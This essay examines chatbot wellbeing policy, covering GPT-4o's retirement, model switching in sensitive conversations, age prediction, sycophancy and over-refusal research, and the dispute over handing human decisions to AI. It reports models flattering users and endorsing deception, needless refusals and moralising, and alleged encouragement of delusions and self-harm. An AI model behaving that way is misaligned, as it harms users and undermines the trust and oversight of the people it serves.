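This time OpenAI had measured how many users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it was only 0.1 per cent. That is good evidence that most people had moved on, but we can learn little from it about those who had not. Most users could not choose GPT-4o, because they did not pay for ChatGPT. If one user in twenty could, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with the choice. The figure also does not show how much the model mattered to the people who still used it, just as the little time hens spend in a nest does not show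 how hard they work to reach it.

OpenAI did not say it was retiring the model for its users' own good, so the decision was not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. One could still argue that losing a flattering companion was good for people who had become attached to it. Their distress neither refutes nor supports this, because people can miss something whether it was good or bad for them. To find out, OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from some of these users a few months before the others and asked both groups how they were doing.

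### A different model for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer. As evidence for the switch, OpenAI said that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to talk out of following them.

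Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o reacted strongly to the replies they were getting. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the new system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switch applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

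Turley's description covers more than the example of acute distress. Most people who raise an emotional subject are not in crisis, and someone writing a sad scene for a novel may not be upset at all. Users also had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it. OpenAI might reasonably deny an opt-out to someone in danger, but it could still have shown every user a notice when the model changed.

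*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91 per cent of the time on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI developed the standard with the help of doctors. The test scored the model's replies and did not measure what happened to the people who received them.

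### Estimating users' ages

In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, which include the account's age, the times of day the person is active and their stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about and states that the estimate can override the date of birth a user has given.

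ChatGPT shows less graphic violence and less content promoting extreme diets to people the system classifies as minors, and it restricts romantic role play with them. OpenAI also applies these limits when it is unsure of a user's age. If it moves an adult's account into the teen version, it notifies them by email but doesn't ask permission first. They can reverse the change by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

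ChatGPT's age-detection system has put some adults in the teen version by mistake, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many object to giving more personal details to get out of it. At one stage of testing, the system also mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, according to NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases*.

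An adult whose account is mistakenly restricted gets an email and has a reason to appeal, while a 15-year-old whose account is mistakenly left unrestricted has no reason to report it. If OpenAI judged the system by its appeals, the system would look too strict even if it were too lax.

### More latitude for adults

The age estimates were partly meant to let OpenAI relax its rules for everyone else. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also admitted to "overly cautious or preachy responses" and promised a version for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe an update in March 2026 as reducing unnecessary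 caveats and dead ends, but give no figures.

The plans for adults included erotica, which OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they feared unhealthy emotional dependence and expected minors to get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead. It later postponed the launch, partly because of internal caution and unsolved technical problems. The advisers had less power than the Kenyan wildlife board, which for a time could block the rhino move.

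Altman's complaint and the advisers' warning are both plausible because they concern different people. A rule that irritates a contented adult may protect someone who is lonely or unwell, and OpenAI often cannot tell the two apart.

### The companies' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Both companies want their models to care about users' lasting interests without flattering or lecturing them.

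Much of the Model Spec's guidance on wellbeing concerns particular dangers. In October 2025 OpenAI extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. It also added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which bars the model from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Under the Spec, if a user appears to be making a mistake, the model should voice concern and then generally respect the user's decision.

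Anthropic relies more on a general standard. It wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. If a person turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy. It also lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious model.

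OpenAI's rules are easier to test, because an evaluator can usually tell whether a reply encouraged a delusion. Anthropic's standard covers situations that nobody has listed, but it requires Claude to predict what a person would endorse after thinking it over. Language models' estimates of wellbeing have been least accurate for the least satisfied people, so Claude's predictions may also be least accurate for these people, for whom accuracy matters most. A chatbot can also change what people endorse. After an AI system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, for example, he would have approved of the change.

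### Flattery and needless refusals

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering. The company had started giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem. People often like agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

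*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Their satisfaction would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the advice had helped.

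Röttger, Kirk and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) tests for needless refusals with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in the programming language Python. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. Llama 2 and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are long out of date, so neither figure describes today's chatbots.

A model can pass a refusal test and still be overprotective. The models that advised autistic users to turn down social invitations answered the question each time, so a count of refusals would have missed the problem. Moralising is also hard to count, because a warning that one user finds preachy may be useful to another.

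### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Anthropic published a study of a subtler harm in January 2026. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues had an AI system classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for three ways in which a chatbot might undermine a person's own judgement:

- It could distort their beliefs, for instance by confirming a theory that they are being persecuted.
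- It could replace their values, for instance by telling them what to prioritise in a relationship.
- It could take over their actions, for instance by writing a message to a partner that they send unchanged.

Severe potential for distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for values and one in 6,000 for actions. These rates are low, but one in 1,300 is about 770 in every million conversations. The study measured only the potential for harm because the researchers could see the conversations but not the rest of the users' lives. For example, someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have thought carefully about it first.

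Users rated these conversations higher than others. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, the ratings fell below average, and some users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, so ratings failed as a check in those cases.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They accuse it of doing too little for people in danger, the opposite failure to preachiness. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the complaints, which share long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Arizona also alleges that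 it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Florida filed the first such suit by a state in June. In its announcement, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. California followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had made deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

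The eight states also object to GPT-4o's agreeable manner, which its admirers fought to keep. They argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. If the states are right, some of the harm came from a wish to keep people using the product rather than from a sincere mistake about what was good for them.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said that no system can be perfect, but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures suggest that ordinary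 use is unremarkable, but the lawsuits are about a small minority of users, who barely affect an average.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue that the people harmed were already in crisis before they used ChatGPT. That could be true of many of them without settling whether ChatGPT made things worse. A better test would compare them with similar people in crisis who did not use a chatbot, as researchers compare relocated turtles with resident ones.

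The trials may not provide that comparison. The states are relying mainly on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product's safety. A verdict for either side would not show how often ChatGPT harms people. The states also want the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works.

### Why false alarms and missed crises trade off

A system that looks for people in danger needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to act on. Requiring stronger evidence means interfering with fewer people who are fine but missing more who are in danger. Because few users are in danger at any time, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

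In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Take a million users, of whom 1,500 are in danger, and an invented detector with three settings:

| Setting | Share of people in danger flagged | Share of others flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
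| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitive | 98% | 5% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

On the medium setting, seven out of eight alarms are false. The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 998,500 people who are not in danger, or 9,985 people, and correctly flags 90 per cent of the 1,500 who are, or 1,350 people.

Moving from strict to medium finds another 450 people in danger, with 20 extra false alarms for each. Moving from medium to sensitive finds only 120 more, with 333 extra false alarms for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If the user sees a helpline number or gets a more careful reply, 333 needless interventions may be acceptable to reach one suicidal person, but they would be far too many if each alarm brought the police to someone's door.

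A company can therefore use the sensitive setting for mild responses and require stronger evidence for drastic ones. OpenAI already has responses of different severity. It may switch models for an emotional message, and it notifies some parents when it detects acute distress in a teenager. A mistaken notification could reveal something the teenager had good reason to keep private.

Companies could reduce both kinds of error with a better detector. But finding a person in danger is useful only if the response helps, and a person counts as found in the table even if the reply makes them feel worse. The 0.15 per cent also excludes anyone in danger who gives no explicit sign of it.

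### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A chatbot that changes models or adds a helpline number makes a small decision about one person. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand much larger decisions to superintelligent AI.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to AI systems. According to her sources, some employees believe that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show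 they are safer.

Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

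Leaders at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that people will become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, which is close to what Minsky predicted in 1970.

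Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro explains that Amodei thought the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also wants people to supervise AI that helps to build its successors.

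A follow-up by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. On 5 December, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

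Some people who expect humans to hand over control to AI do not want this to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. His view is a prediction about what people will be able to prevent, so evidence that AI makes good decisions would not answer it.

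Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, though some decisions fall between the two. Self-driving cars are a strong case for delegation because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and anyone can count them. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps with criteria derived from human values. Such systems would need a view of what is good for people, and no measure like a crash count would show when that view was wrong. People could still object to the results, but objecting would protect them only if they could still change the system.
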